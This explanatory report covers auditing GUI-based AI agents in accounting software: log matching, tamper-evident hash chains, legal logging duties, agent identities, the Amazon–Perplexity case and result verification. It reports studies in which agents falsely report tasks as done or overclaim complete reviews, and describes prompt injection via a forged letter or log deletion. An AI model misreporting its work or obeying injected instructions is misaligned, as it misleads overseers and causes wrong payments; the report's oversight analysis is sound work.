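A second test used 96 tasks and four agents. Success rose by 2 to 11.5 percentage points, but this comparison favours Tactile. For each task, Liu and colleagues took the best result from three settings, including one without Tactile. The combined score therefore couldn't be lower than the score without Tactile, and the extra attempts could raise it even if Tactile did nothing. They describe the combined score as an upper bound.

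Both tests measured how often agents finished their tasks, not whether a reviewer could reconstruct a run more accurately from Tactile's log. The evidence for the log's value in auditing is therefore mostly its design and a few example runs. Researchers could test this fairly simply by planting mistakes in a set of runs, giving some reviewers the Tactile log and others only clicks and screenshots, and counting the mistakes each group found.

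Tactile would also work less reliably with some old software. An accounting program may expose a button without a name, or show no clear response after saving. Even when Tactile's evidence is good, it comes from the interface, so a "Posted" message doesn't prove that the entry is in the accounts.

### Matching the action log to the application log

A reviewer can start with the application log and look for the agent action behind each change. A simple rule treats an action *a* and a change *c* as a match if they involve the same login and record, and if:

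0 ≤ *t*꜀ − *t*ₐ − *d* ≤ *w*

Here *t*ₐ is the time of the action in the agent's log, *t*꜀ is the time of the change in the application log, *d* is how far the application's clock runs ahead of the agent's, and *w* is the longest time the application normally takes to save. In the example entry, the payment's timestamp in the application log is two seconds later than the click's timestamp in the agent's log. If the application's clock was 1.5 seconds ahead, the save took half a second.

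Setting both machines' clocks from the same time server keeps *d* close to zero. The agent's log also needs step numbers, because several actions can have the same timestamp. In Anthropic's local transcripts, for example, all messages from one call to the model are stamped with the time of that call, and Anthropic tells customers to preserve the order in which it returns the messages.

Applied to a morning's work, the matching might produce this:

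| Agent's log | Accounting program's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:31, clicked Yes | 10:41:33, Hallam Timber's bank details changed | The click caused the change |
| 10:42:17, clicked Post | 10:42:19, invoice 2087 paid | The click caused the payment |
| 10:46:02, clicked Post | No entry | The click missed, or the program rejected the payment |
| No entry | 11:15:40, Hallam Glass's bank details changed | Someone else used the login, or the agent's log has a gap |

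The unmatched rows deserve the most attention. If a click has no matching change, the agent may have reported a payment that never happened. A change with no matching click is potentially worse, because nobody has yet explained who made it. If the agent shares a clerk's login, the reviewer will find many such changes and may not be able to tell which were the clerk's.

Matching log entries by time becomes unreliable when several agents work at once or the program records only the minute. If the payment form has a reference field, the agent can enter the task number, T-0917, and the reviewer can search for it in both logs. The agent could mistype the number, so the reviewer should still compare the invoice and amount.

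Some old programs record only who last edited a supplier's entry, not the previous bank details. In that case, the company could compare exports of the supplier and payment lists from before and after each run. This would show the changes, though not always which login made them.

### Making a log tamper-evident

A log is tamper-evident if a reviewer can detect that someone has altered it. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short code that changes if the data changes, and it is impractical to find different data with the same code. The logging program computes a code for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous code:

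*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its code, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone later changes £1,840 to £1,480 in entry 20, the codes for that entry and every entry after it will no longer match.

A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code or delete the last few entries, so the company needs to store the latest code and the number of entries where that person can't change them. Sending both to an outside accountant every evening would protect everything logged up to that point. Changes made before that evening's copy is sent could still go undetected.

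The agent shouldn't be able to write to the log. If it runs on the same machine with permission to edit log files, a prompt injection could instruct it to delete the record of what it did. Anthropic records local transcripts on its own servers as requests arrive, so editing a file on the user's computer doesn't change the record. It also marks as unverified any earlier reply that it can't match to a captured response.

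Exported logs also need protection from editing. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), updated in December 2025, describes compliance exports as "immutable" log files. Even if OpenAI's copy is immutable, an employee could edit the copy their company downloads. Recording a hash at download would make such an edit detectable. With Amazon's storage, permission to write a file normally includes permission to overwrite one with the same name, so a company that stores browser recordings there should turn on version history or a write-once lock.

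A hash chain can't establish that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the logger recorded the wrong button, the chain will preserve the mistake, which is another reason to compare the entries with the application log.

### What screenshots capture by accident

A screenshot of the Pay invoice window may also show a payroll file, a customer's address or a colleague's message about being ill. With twenty-one screenshots per payment, the log can accumulate a lot of personal information that nobody meant to collect. An API log can contain sensitive data too, but usually only what was in the request or reply.

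Turning screenshots off in one place may not remove them everywhere. If a Copilot Studio customer chooses "Data without screenshots", the transcript still contains them. Anthropic says the safety checks on its browser agents can receive the latest screenshot, and that the company can keep a copy in its record of the check. A customer deciding how long to keep screenshots therefore also needs to find out what the vendor keeps.

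Text logs can expose sensitive data too. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in its session transcripts and advises customers to treat the transcripts as sensitive. Its guide to monitoring Cowork gives a similar warning about exported tool inputs, which can include file paths and command arguments.

The simplest precaution is to run the agent on a machine with nothing else open. The logging program can also crop each screenshot to the accounting window and keep full screenshots only for the clicks on Yes and Post. Whoever keeps the log should limit access to the saved screenshots and record who opens them.

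Masking can remove evidence a reviewer needs. If the log blacks out Hallam Timber's account number, nobody can use the picture to check that the agent typed it correctly. To allow that check, the company could store a keyed hash of the number, which requires a secret key to compute. An ordinary hash would offer little protection, because a computer can quickly try all 100 million possible eight-digit numbers. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

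The company can delete a screenshot and leave its hash in the chain. Reviewers can still verify the rest of the log, and if someone later produces a copy of the screenshot, they can use the hash to check that it is unchanged. But they can't work out what was on the screen from the hash alone.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (the organisations that use the systems). Other laws can require a different period.

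These duties don't apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law now in force, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they will take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that list includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and the rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Some systems already on the market may get a grace period.

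Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. An agent that only pays Hallam Timber's invoices probably wouldn't qualify, but one that ranks job applicants through an old recruitment program probably would. Its deployer would then have to extend Copilot Studio's default log retention from seven days to at least six months. Ben at Grepture, a software vendor, warns that a company can't recreate logs for a period when it wasn't keeping them.

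US federal agencies follow the controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. AU-6 requires agencies to review the records, which GSA's bot custodians couldn't do because they lacked access to the logs. AU-9 requires agencies to protect the records from unauthorised changes, and AU-11 lets each agency set a retention period that meets its needs and legal duties.

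NIST also addresses the privacy problem. AU-14 covers recording the content of a user's session and calls for agencies to consult lawyers about the recording. An optional addition to AU-3 limits the personal information in audit records.

Neither the AI Act's logging articles nor these NIST controls distinguish a GUI agent from one that uses an API. Both refer to events without specifying whether the event is the click or the payment it causes. If an agency added a machine name and login to the coordinate-only entry, the entry would arguably contain everything on AU-3's list, with "click" as the event and "OK" as the outcome. The payment system would normally have its own record of the payment, but AU-3 doesn't require anyone to connect that record to the click. The closest NIST control is AU-12(1), under which agencies with high-impact systems combine records from different components into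 a single trail with matching times.

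## Whose name is on the agent's action?

An application log normally records which login made a change, not who or what was using the login. If an AI agent works in a clerk's session, the log records its actions under the clerk's name. Organisations that used robotic process automation (RPA) dealt with this by giving many bots their own accounts and making a named person responsible for each one. A company can set up some AI agents the same way. Agents that work in a customer's browser are harder to tell apart from the customer, and Amazon has sued the maker of one such agent.

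### One login, two jobs

Suppose the small company follows the usual rule of separate duties, so Priya maintains suppliers' bank details and Tom pays invoices. The accounting program lets both logins do both jobs because the clerks cover for each other during holidays. One morning, Priya asks an agent on her computer to deal with Hallam Timber's letter and pay its invoice. The program logs this:

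```
10:41:33  PRIYA  Hallam Timber: bank details changed
10:42:19  PRIYA  Invoice 2087 paid, £1,840.00
```

The entries would be identical if Priya had done everything by hand, or if the agent had obeyed an instruction hidden in the letter. An auditor can see that both jobs were done under one login, but not who decided to do them. If the letter turns out to be a forgery, Priya can say the agent acted on its own, and nobody can check that without a good action log. She could also be blamed for a payment she never asked for.

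A stricter program would not let one login both change the details and make the payment. But if Tom uses the same kind of agent, Priya's agent can do the first in her session and Tom's can do the second in his. The log then shows two people, as the rule requires, though neither may have looked at the letter.

The rule protects the company because the second person might catch what the first one missed. Suppose, for illustration, that each clerk independently misses one forged letter in ten. Both will then miss about one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model reading the same letter will tend to make the same mistake, so both could still miss close to one in ten. A second login used by the same model is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check.

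### Bot accounts and custodians

An "attended" bot at GSA used the login of its custodian, the employee who ran it. An "unattended" bot had its own account in the agency's directory, an account GSA calls a non-person entity. Only unattended bots appeared under their own names in the application log. Attended bots had much the same attribution problem as Priya's agent, although an auditor could at least work out from a bot's fixed script what it would have done.

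NASA's Shared Services Center gave a bot called Washington its own identity, including a computer, an email account and permissions within applications, according to Route Fifty's *NASA's newest employee isn't human* (2017). A manager there described it as "a digital employee".

Federal News Network reported that, three years into its RPA programme, the NASA centre had six unattended bots in production and six more in development or testing, and was working through extra layers of security and credentialing. According to ExecutiveGov, Pam Wolfe, who ran NASA's enterprise services division, said auditors liked the idea of unattended bots because they could see that a bot was there.

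A bot account tells an auditor which software acted, but somebody still has to answer for it. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), last updated in April 2025, advises federal agencies on this. It covers "digital workers", a term that includes AI agents, and recommends two named people for each one that could do more than minimal harm:

- The sponsor, who must be a government employee, answers for the digital worker's compliance and decides who has access to it.
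- The custodian runs it day to day, changes its passwords and monitors what goes in and out.

Both have to confirm their responsibility once a year, or every six months if an error could be catastrophic. The agency records their names with the account, and the user ID should show that the account belongs to a digital worker. The playbook is non-binding guidance, but it builds on a government-wide requirement that such identities be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed".

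The custodian should also have access comparable to the digital worker's. This helps prevent a junior employee from using an agent to reach records they couldn't open directly. But it doesn't restore the two-person rule. Suppose the agent's login, AGENT01, can change bank details, and Priya, its custodian, has switched to paying invoices. She could tell the agent to change an account number and then pay the invoice under her own name. The log would show two logins, but one person would have controlled both. The company therefore has to apply the rule both to the logins and to the people who direct them.

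#### Scoring the risk

The playbook includes a scoring system for deciding how much control a digital worker needs. The small company isn't a federal agency, but its agent makes a reasonable test case:

| Factor | Runs alone overnight | Clerk watches and approves |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary business data | 5 | 5 |
| Internal network only | 5 | 5 |
| Output affects other organisations | 25 | 25 |
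| Standard account | 10 | 10 |
| Acts on its own conclusions | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 65 (high) | 50 (moderate) |

If the supplier records included personal information, such as a sole trader's home address, the data score would rise from 5 to 55 and both versions would count as critical. The score depends much more on the data than on how freely the agent acts.

Supervision lowers the score, which makes sense for preventing errors. But it can make attribution harder, because a supervised agent is more likely to be using its supervisor's login.

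#### Privileges no wider than the task

GSA's security guide requires unattended bots to have only the permissions they need. Reviewers determine these permissions from a video of the bot at work and an extract of its workflow. A GUI agent has no fixed workflow to extract, so a company could instead start the agent with very few permissions and add one when a legitimate task fails without it. If AGENT01 can edit suppliers but can't post payments, an instruction hidden in a letter can't make it pay anyone.

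GSA lets several automations share an account if they need the same permissions, although automations with more than a standard user's permissions need a separate account. Sharing reduces administrative work, but an auditor who finds a wrong entry can trace it only to the group of bots that share the account. The playbook is stricter, warning that group accounts make digital workers harder to distinguish and requiring a unique authenticator (a password, key or other proof of identity) for each worker. The stricter rule seems right for AI agents, since an auditor can't read an agent's script to rule it out as the source of the entry.

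#### Passwords and second factors

An unattended bot needs a stored password to log in, which GSA keeps in CyberArk, a commercial password vault that changes passwords frequently. Attended bots use the custodian's password from the Windows credential store, and the guide notes that any program running as that user can read it. Malicious software on the custodian's desktop could therefore take the password and use it elsewhere under the custodian's name.

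Multi-factor login is awkward for software because it requires a second proof of identity, often a code sent to a phone. GSA suggests that each system's owner document whether bots use their own identifiers or their custodian's, and how multi-factor login works for them. For many attended bots, the custodian signs in through the agency's single sign-on service and the bot then works under that account. The second factor shows that the custodian was present at sign-in, but it doesn't show who clicked Post an hour later.

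For high-risk digital workers, the playbook calls for a cryptographic key kept in hardware so that nobody can copy it. An old accounting program that accepts only a username and password couldn't use such a key, but the company could still require one to log in to the machine where the agent runs.

### How today's agents log in

According to Ping Identity's *Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)*, agents that use APIs can have their own identities and short-lived access tokens, while GUI agents tend to use human-style logins and shared accounts. GUI agents also often rely on long sessions that an attacker could hijack. Ping Identity sells identity software, so it has an interest in the problem, but its description fits the accounting example well.

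How serious this is depends on how the agent gets in.

| Login method | Name in the application log | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own browser session | The user's | Whatever the user can reach in that session |
| A separate machine and account | The agent's | Whatever the account's role and the machine allow |
| Stored credentials that the model can't see | That of whoever owns the credentials | Whatever that account can reach |

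Running the agent in the user's own browser session is the easiest option to set up because the user has already logged in. It is also the worst for attribution. The agent may be able to reach the user's email and bank as well as the site it needs. A vendor can restrict which sites the agent opens, but the agent still acts as the user on each permitted site.

A separate machine keeps the agent away from the clerk's files and open windows. Microsoft offers pools of cloud-hosted PCs for agents in Copilot Studio. These machines are registered in the customer's directory and device-management system, so administrators can apply company policies to them. If the accounting program logs the machine as well as the login, an auditor could also identify the agent's work by machine. But an agent that opens the program there with Priya's password will still appear as Priya, so it needs its own account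 too.

Hiding credentials from the model addresses the separate problem of leaks. If a clerk types a password into the agent's instructions, the password can end up in transcripts, and a malicious web page might trick the agent into revealing it. Microsoft encrypts stored credentials, in its own platform or in a customer's key vault, and doesn't expose them to the model. The agent can still use them to log in overnight with no one present.

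If an agent logs in with hidden credentials, an attacker who takes control of it can't read the password but can still use the open session. Hidden credentials can also make actions harder to attribute, because Microsoft lets customers reuse them across several agents and automations. If four agents log in to an accounting program as AGENT01, the program's log won't show which one acted. Copilot Studio's log records the credentials each run used, so a reviewer could often identify the agent by comparing the times in the two logs. Giving each agent its own account would be simpler.

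### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A company decides which accounts its agents get on its own systems, but the owner of another website may not want the agents there at all. The main legal test so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon in the customer's logged-in account.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon said it had told Perplexity that all agents in its store must act transparently. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity allegedly deliberately released a version of Comet that got around it within 24 hours.

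According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

#### The injunction and the appeal

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the appeals court in that case held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. On 9 March 2026, a district judge followed that precedent and temporarily barred Comet's assistant from customers' Amazon accounts.

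Perplexity appealed. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung raised the possibility that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. On that view, Perplexity would be the one gaining access.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and lifted the injunction on 4 August. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the ruling depended heavily on Comet's design. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon itself. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the browser to carry out. The judges held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

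The Ninth Circuit judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person accessing Amazon was the customer. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

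The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in this statute and to the evidence before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, so the ruling doesn't settle who would bear the loss if an agent bought the wrong thing or paid the wrong supplier.

The ruling may not protect an agent whose browser runs in the vendor's cloud. The vendor's machine then contacts the website, so a court could reasonably decide that the vendor is the one gaining access. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that a provider could cross some undefined line and become the legally relevant actor. He also asked where the ruling leaves users. If the user is the one accessing the site, Amazon might have a claim against the user, and the court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms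 of service.

#### Back to the district court

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued in its filing, quoted by MLex (2026), that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicted with what Perplexity's own servers did. The judges had relied on an account in which those servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so evidence of direct contact would undermine the reasoning behind the August ruling. The case has returned to the district court,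 and there is no final judgment yet on whether Comet may shop on Amazon.

The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods, and that what they share is kept in secure storage for the agent to use. Both accounts can be true, because a company can store a password without showing it to the model.

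### Signing an agent's requests

Amazon's complaint about identification has a partial technical answer. A browser already sends each website a short text naming itself, but any program can send the same text. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposal developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, works roughly like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key *k* secret and publishes the public key *K* at a web address it controls.
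2. For each request, the operator's software writes a short message *m* containing the website's address, the time and an expiry time. It computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*) and attaches it to the request.
3. The website looks up *K* and computes Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed that exact message.

The address and expiry time make it harder for an attacker to copy a signed request and reuse it elsewhere or later. With a valid signature, the site can log "customer 4471, through agent X" instead of just "customer 4471". This would help an auditor, or a customer who disputes an order.

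The signature identifies the operator, though, not the customer who gave the instruction. It also can't show that the customer wanted this particular purchase. For that, the agent would need to carry a separate permission, such as one that lets it spend up to £200 on the customer's behalf until Friday. The site could check the purchase against the limit and keep the permission with the order.

Signing requests is harder when the agent runs in the user's own browser. The user and the agent take turns in the same session, so the browser has to sign only the agent's requests, and the website has to trust it to do so. The operator also can't put the same private key in every copy of the browser, because somebody would extract it and impersonate the agent. The operator could instead give each copy its own key or sign the requests on its servers.

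Most importantly, signing can't expose an agent that doesn't sign, and such an agent may still look like a person. A signature only lets a site confirm that a visitor is the agent it claims to be.

### Identified agents are easier to block

The main objection to such schemes, and a realistic one, is that a website could use them to shut out agents its customers have chosen. Amazon says outside agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. It has also complained that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages, which is more a commercial objection than a security one. When the appeals court lifted the injunction against Perplexity, it wrote that blocking the assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

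Site owners have legitimate reasons to block some agents. An agent may place orders by mistake, collect other people's data or send enough requests to slow the site down. Owners can deal with these problems more precisely if they know which agent is responsible. Otherwise, they may block every visitor that behaves unusually, including some people.

But if sites block the agents that identify themselves and miss the ones that don't, developers have a good reason to hide theirs. Site owners would then mostly use signatures to identify agents whose developers were willing to disclose them.

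As a compromise, sites could set rules for conduct, such as a limit on orders per hour, and apply them equally to every signed agent, including their own. They could also ask for a signature only for consequential actions, like placing an order, and let agents browse as freely as people do. Either approach would give an auditor most of the benefit of signatures. But a retailer that doesn't want to lose the chance to show its customers ads probably wouldn't be satisfied, so whether customers can use an agent that identifies itself may depend more on contract and competition law than on cryptography.

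## Can a wrong result be detected and undone?

Even when the records show which agent made a payment, someone must check whether it was right. The agent's report is weak evidence, because agents often report success on tasks they have failed. Comparing the request with the application's data is more reliable, and accountants have methods for this that suit agents well. Undoing a wrong result is harder, because although a clerk can usually correct a supplier's record, no software can guarantee that a payment will be returned.

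### False completion

A false completion occurs when an agent reports that a task is done but the application's data show that it is not. It is worse than a visible failure because nobody looks for the problem.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 tasks twice on websites they hosted themselves. One run used the normal site, and the other added an obstacle such as a slow server, a decoy record or a false "Saved" message. They scored each run on the data the website had stored and ignored the agent's claims. Among six agents that read the page's text, 54% to 85% of the obstacle runs they declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. For three agents that saw only screenshots, the range was 65% to 94%.

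Some agents reported success less often, but those reports were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 reported completion in only about 65% of its runs with obstacles, and 55% of those reports were wrong. The screenshot-only agents often got stuck repeating the same action, which is at least easy to notice.

These rates are high partly because the researchers made the websites difficult, but people coped better than the agents. The obstacles lowered people's first-attempt success rate from 76% to 66% on a subset of 140 tasks, while the six text-reading agents lost 18 to 28 percentage points on the full set.

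False confirmations caused more failures than any other obstacle, and agents failed 70% of the runs that included them. In one task, the agent had to return an item to an online shop. The site showed a success message, but its server had not saved the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the task finished at the fifth step without opening the order to check.

Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, used software closer to the small company's old accounting program. They gave six models 28 Windows tasks, many of them in business and healthcare applications, and compared each agent's report with the state it left behind. With instructions written by experts, the numbers of tasks were:

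| Model | Reported done, correct | Reported done, wrong | Not completed, no damage | Not completed, damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

Three of Opus 4.6's 25 reports of success were wrong (12%), as were 8 of Kimi K2.5's 20 (40%). Each model attempted each task only once, so these percentages are rough. GPT-5.4 did no damage, but it completed only one task, so a company needs to look at both completions and damage before calling an agent safe.

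In one run, an agent added a patient to a dental practice's records and returned a plausible summary marked "success", but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A receptionist who read only the summary might not discover the error until the insurer rejected a claim.

Other studies found that agents rarely report their failures. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a system that runs several GUI agents in parallel failed 125 tasks and reported success on 111 of them. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that went through a plausible series of screens and reported success without checking the saved state or the exported file.

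Newer models have the same tendency, at least in other kinds of work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, to review sets of files small enough for every model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

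More reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent false reports of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a reasoning model that reasoned about why its action should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had. In the paper's customer service simulations, false reports of success made up 45% of failures in the airline setting and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. The settings differ in other ways too, but independent checking would plausibly make false reports rarer.

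### Judging a run from its screenshots

A verifier is a separate program or model that checks the outcome without relying on the agent's own report. One common kind is a language model that reads the screenshots and actions from a run and decides whether the agent succeeded.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. A further pass checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

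They measured its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The verifier's agreement with human judgments was 0.64 on 140 runs and 0.58 on another 106. On that second set, the human annotators' agreement with one another was between 0.53 and 0.57, so the verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But people often disagreed about whether an agent had succeeded.

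The Universal Verifier wrongly passed 1% of failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, compared with 45% and 60% for an older verifier, WebVoyager. The 8% is the better guide for a new user because the developers had tuned the Universal Verifier on the first set. Its main weakness is that it rejected about a third of the successful runs.

Suppose an agent reports 1,000 payments as done and 100 of them are wrong. A verifier that passes 8% of failures and rejects 31% of successes would let 8 wrong payments through and flag the other 92. It would also flag 279 correct ones. A clerk would have 371 payments to check instead of 1,000, and three quarters of those would be correct. This reduces the clerk's work, but after many false alarms the clerk may stop looking carefully.

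Long tasks are harder to judge. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves doing pairs of similar desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that each recording showed competent work that didn't match the request. On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, accepted 72% of the correct runs and rejected 90% of the incorrect ones.

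In one mismatched recording, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon and then coloured and exported it as requested. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a run that had published text nobody asked for.

### Checking the data

A verifier can also read the application's stored data. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a hard-coded checker of this kind agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a language model judging the same runs. But these checkers make mistakes too, especially when they haven't been carefully written for a specific task. *SCALECUA* (2026) generates tasks and their checks automatically, and its checks agreed with expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 runs.

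A good check compares the data before and after the run to find both missing changes and changes nobody requested. The result is right only if the changes made are exactly those the company requested. Suppose the company asked the agent to update Hallam Timber's bank details, but the agent entered them in Hallam Tiling's record. The comparison would show that Hallam Timber's record had not been updated and that Hallam Tiling's had been changed instead. Checking only whether invoice 2087 was paid would miss both errors.

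Both experiments with stored data worked this way. In one of Yin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to mark five invoice emails as read. It failed if it marked only four or if it marked a sixth email. In a working office, other people change records during the run, so the company would have to limit Δ to changes made under the agent's login.

*Goal-Autopilot* (2026) turns such checks into a rule for stopping. The controlling program can end a run as "done" only if an executable check passes, and otherwise the run ends with an admission that it has stalled. The paper proves that

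status = DONE ⇒ *G*

where *G* is the true condition for success. The proof assumes that no check ever passes when its condition is false, and that the plan's conditions cover the whole goal. If both hold, the model's confidence has no influence on the result. An overly strict check can only cause an unnecessary stop. These assumptions do most of the work, however. If the plan leaves out the account number, the program can still declare a payment to the wrong account done.

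### Control totals

Accountants had to deal with confident but mistaken reports long before AI agents existed, and one of their methods is the control total. Before someone enters a batch of transactions, another person adds up certain figures from the original documents. Once the entries are made, that person compares these totals with the ones in the accounting program.

Suppose the small company's agent has put Hallam Timber's new bank details in Hallam Tiling's record. The company then gives the agent three invoices to pay, including one for £1,840 from Hallam Timber. The agent pays that money into Hallam Timber's old account.

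| Total | From the documents | From the accounting program |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the amounts | £2,875.50 | £2,875.50 |
| Sum of the account numbers | 1,283,586 | 1,268,019 |

Only the last row, the sum of the account numbers, shows the mistake. Auditors call this sum a hash total (unrelated to the hash functions that protect logs). It has no meaning in itself, but it changes if any single number is wrong. The count would reveal a missing or duplicate payment, and the sum of the amounts would reveal most typing errors in them.

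Control totals take little effort and don't depend on how the agent works, but they can miss errors that cancel out, such as paying one supplier £100 too much and another £100 too little. A total can also show that something is wrong without showing which payment is wrong, so small batches make the error easier to find. The person who works out the totals has to use the original documents, because if the agent misreads a letter and then supplies the figures for the total, the two totals being compared will contain the same mistake.

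### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events and explaining every difference. The company could compare its list of approved payments with the accounting program's ledger, and the ledger with the bank statement. The bank statement is particularly good evidence because the bank produces it and the agent can't edit it.

Each kind of mismatch suggests a different problem. If the ledger says that invoice 2087 is paid but no money has left the bank, the bank may have rejected the payment. If money has left the bank but the ledger has no entry for it, someone may have paid outside the program. Two bank payments for one approved invoice suggest that the agent tried again because it didn't detect that its first attempt had worked.

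A bank is more likely to recover a wrong payment if the company reports it before the recipient withdraws the money. A company that reconciles once a month might find one four weeks late. If an agent makes payments every day, it makes sense to reconcile every day, and a simple program can do most of the matching.

Neither method can detect a forged letter, since all the records will match it. The company still has to check new bank details with the supplier by calling a number it already had.

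### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

Once someone has found a mistake, the remedy depends on what kind of action caused it. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, distinguish three kinds:

- The user can completely undo a reversible action through the normal interface. An example is clearing a draft text field.
- A compensatable action has a lasting effect that a further action can offset. If the agent announces the wrong meeting date, it can send a correction, but people will already have read the first message.
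- Nobody can undo or offset an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting an archive.

The twenty-one steps of the Hallam Timber task fall into these groups:

| Steps | What the agent does | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Finds Hallam Timber and opens its bank details | Reversible, by closing the record |
| 6–10 | Types the new details into the form | Reversible, by clicking Cancel |
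| 11 | Clicks Save, which opens a warning box | Reversible, by clicking No |
| 12 | Clicks Yes and overwrites the old details | Reversible if someone kept the old details and nobody has paid the new account, otherwise compensatable at best |
| 13–19 | Finds the invoice and prepares the payment | Reversible, by clicking Cancel |
| 20 | Clicks Post and pays | Compensatable if the money can come back, otherwise irreversible |
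| 21 | Closes a message | Nothing to undo |

An action that can be fully undone at first may not be later. Right after step 12, a clerk can retype the old account number and no harm is done. After step 20, retyping it corrects the record but doesn't bring back the £1,840. The company should save the old bank details before the agent starts, since the program may not keep them.

Step 20 records a payment in the ledger and sends the money. A clerk can reverse the ledger entry by posting an opposite one, but recovering the money depends on the bank and the recipient. Yang and colleagues class completed financial settlements as irreversible, which is the safer assumption when designing controls.

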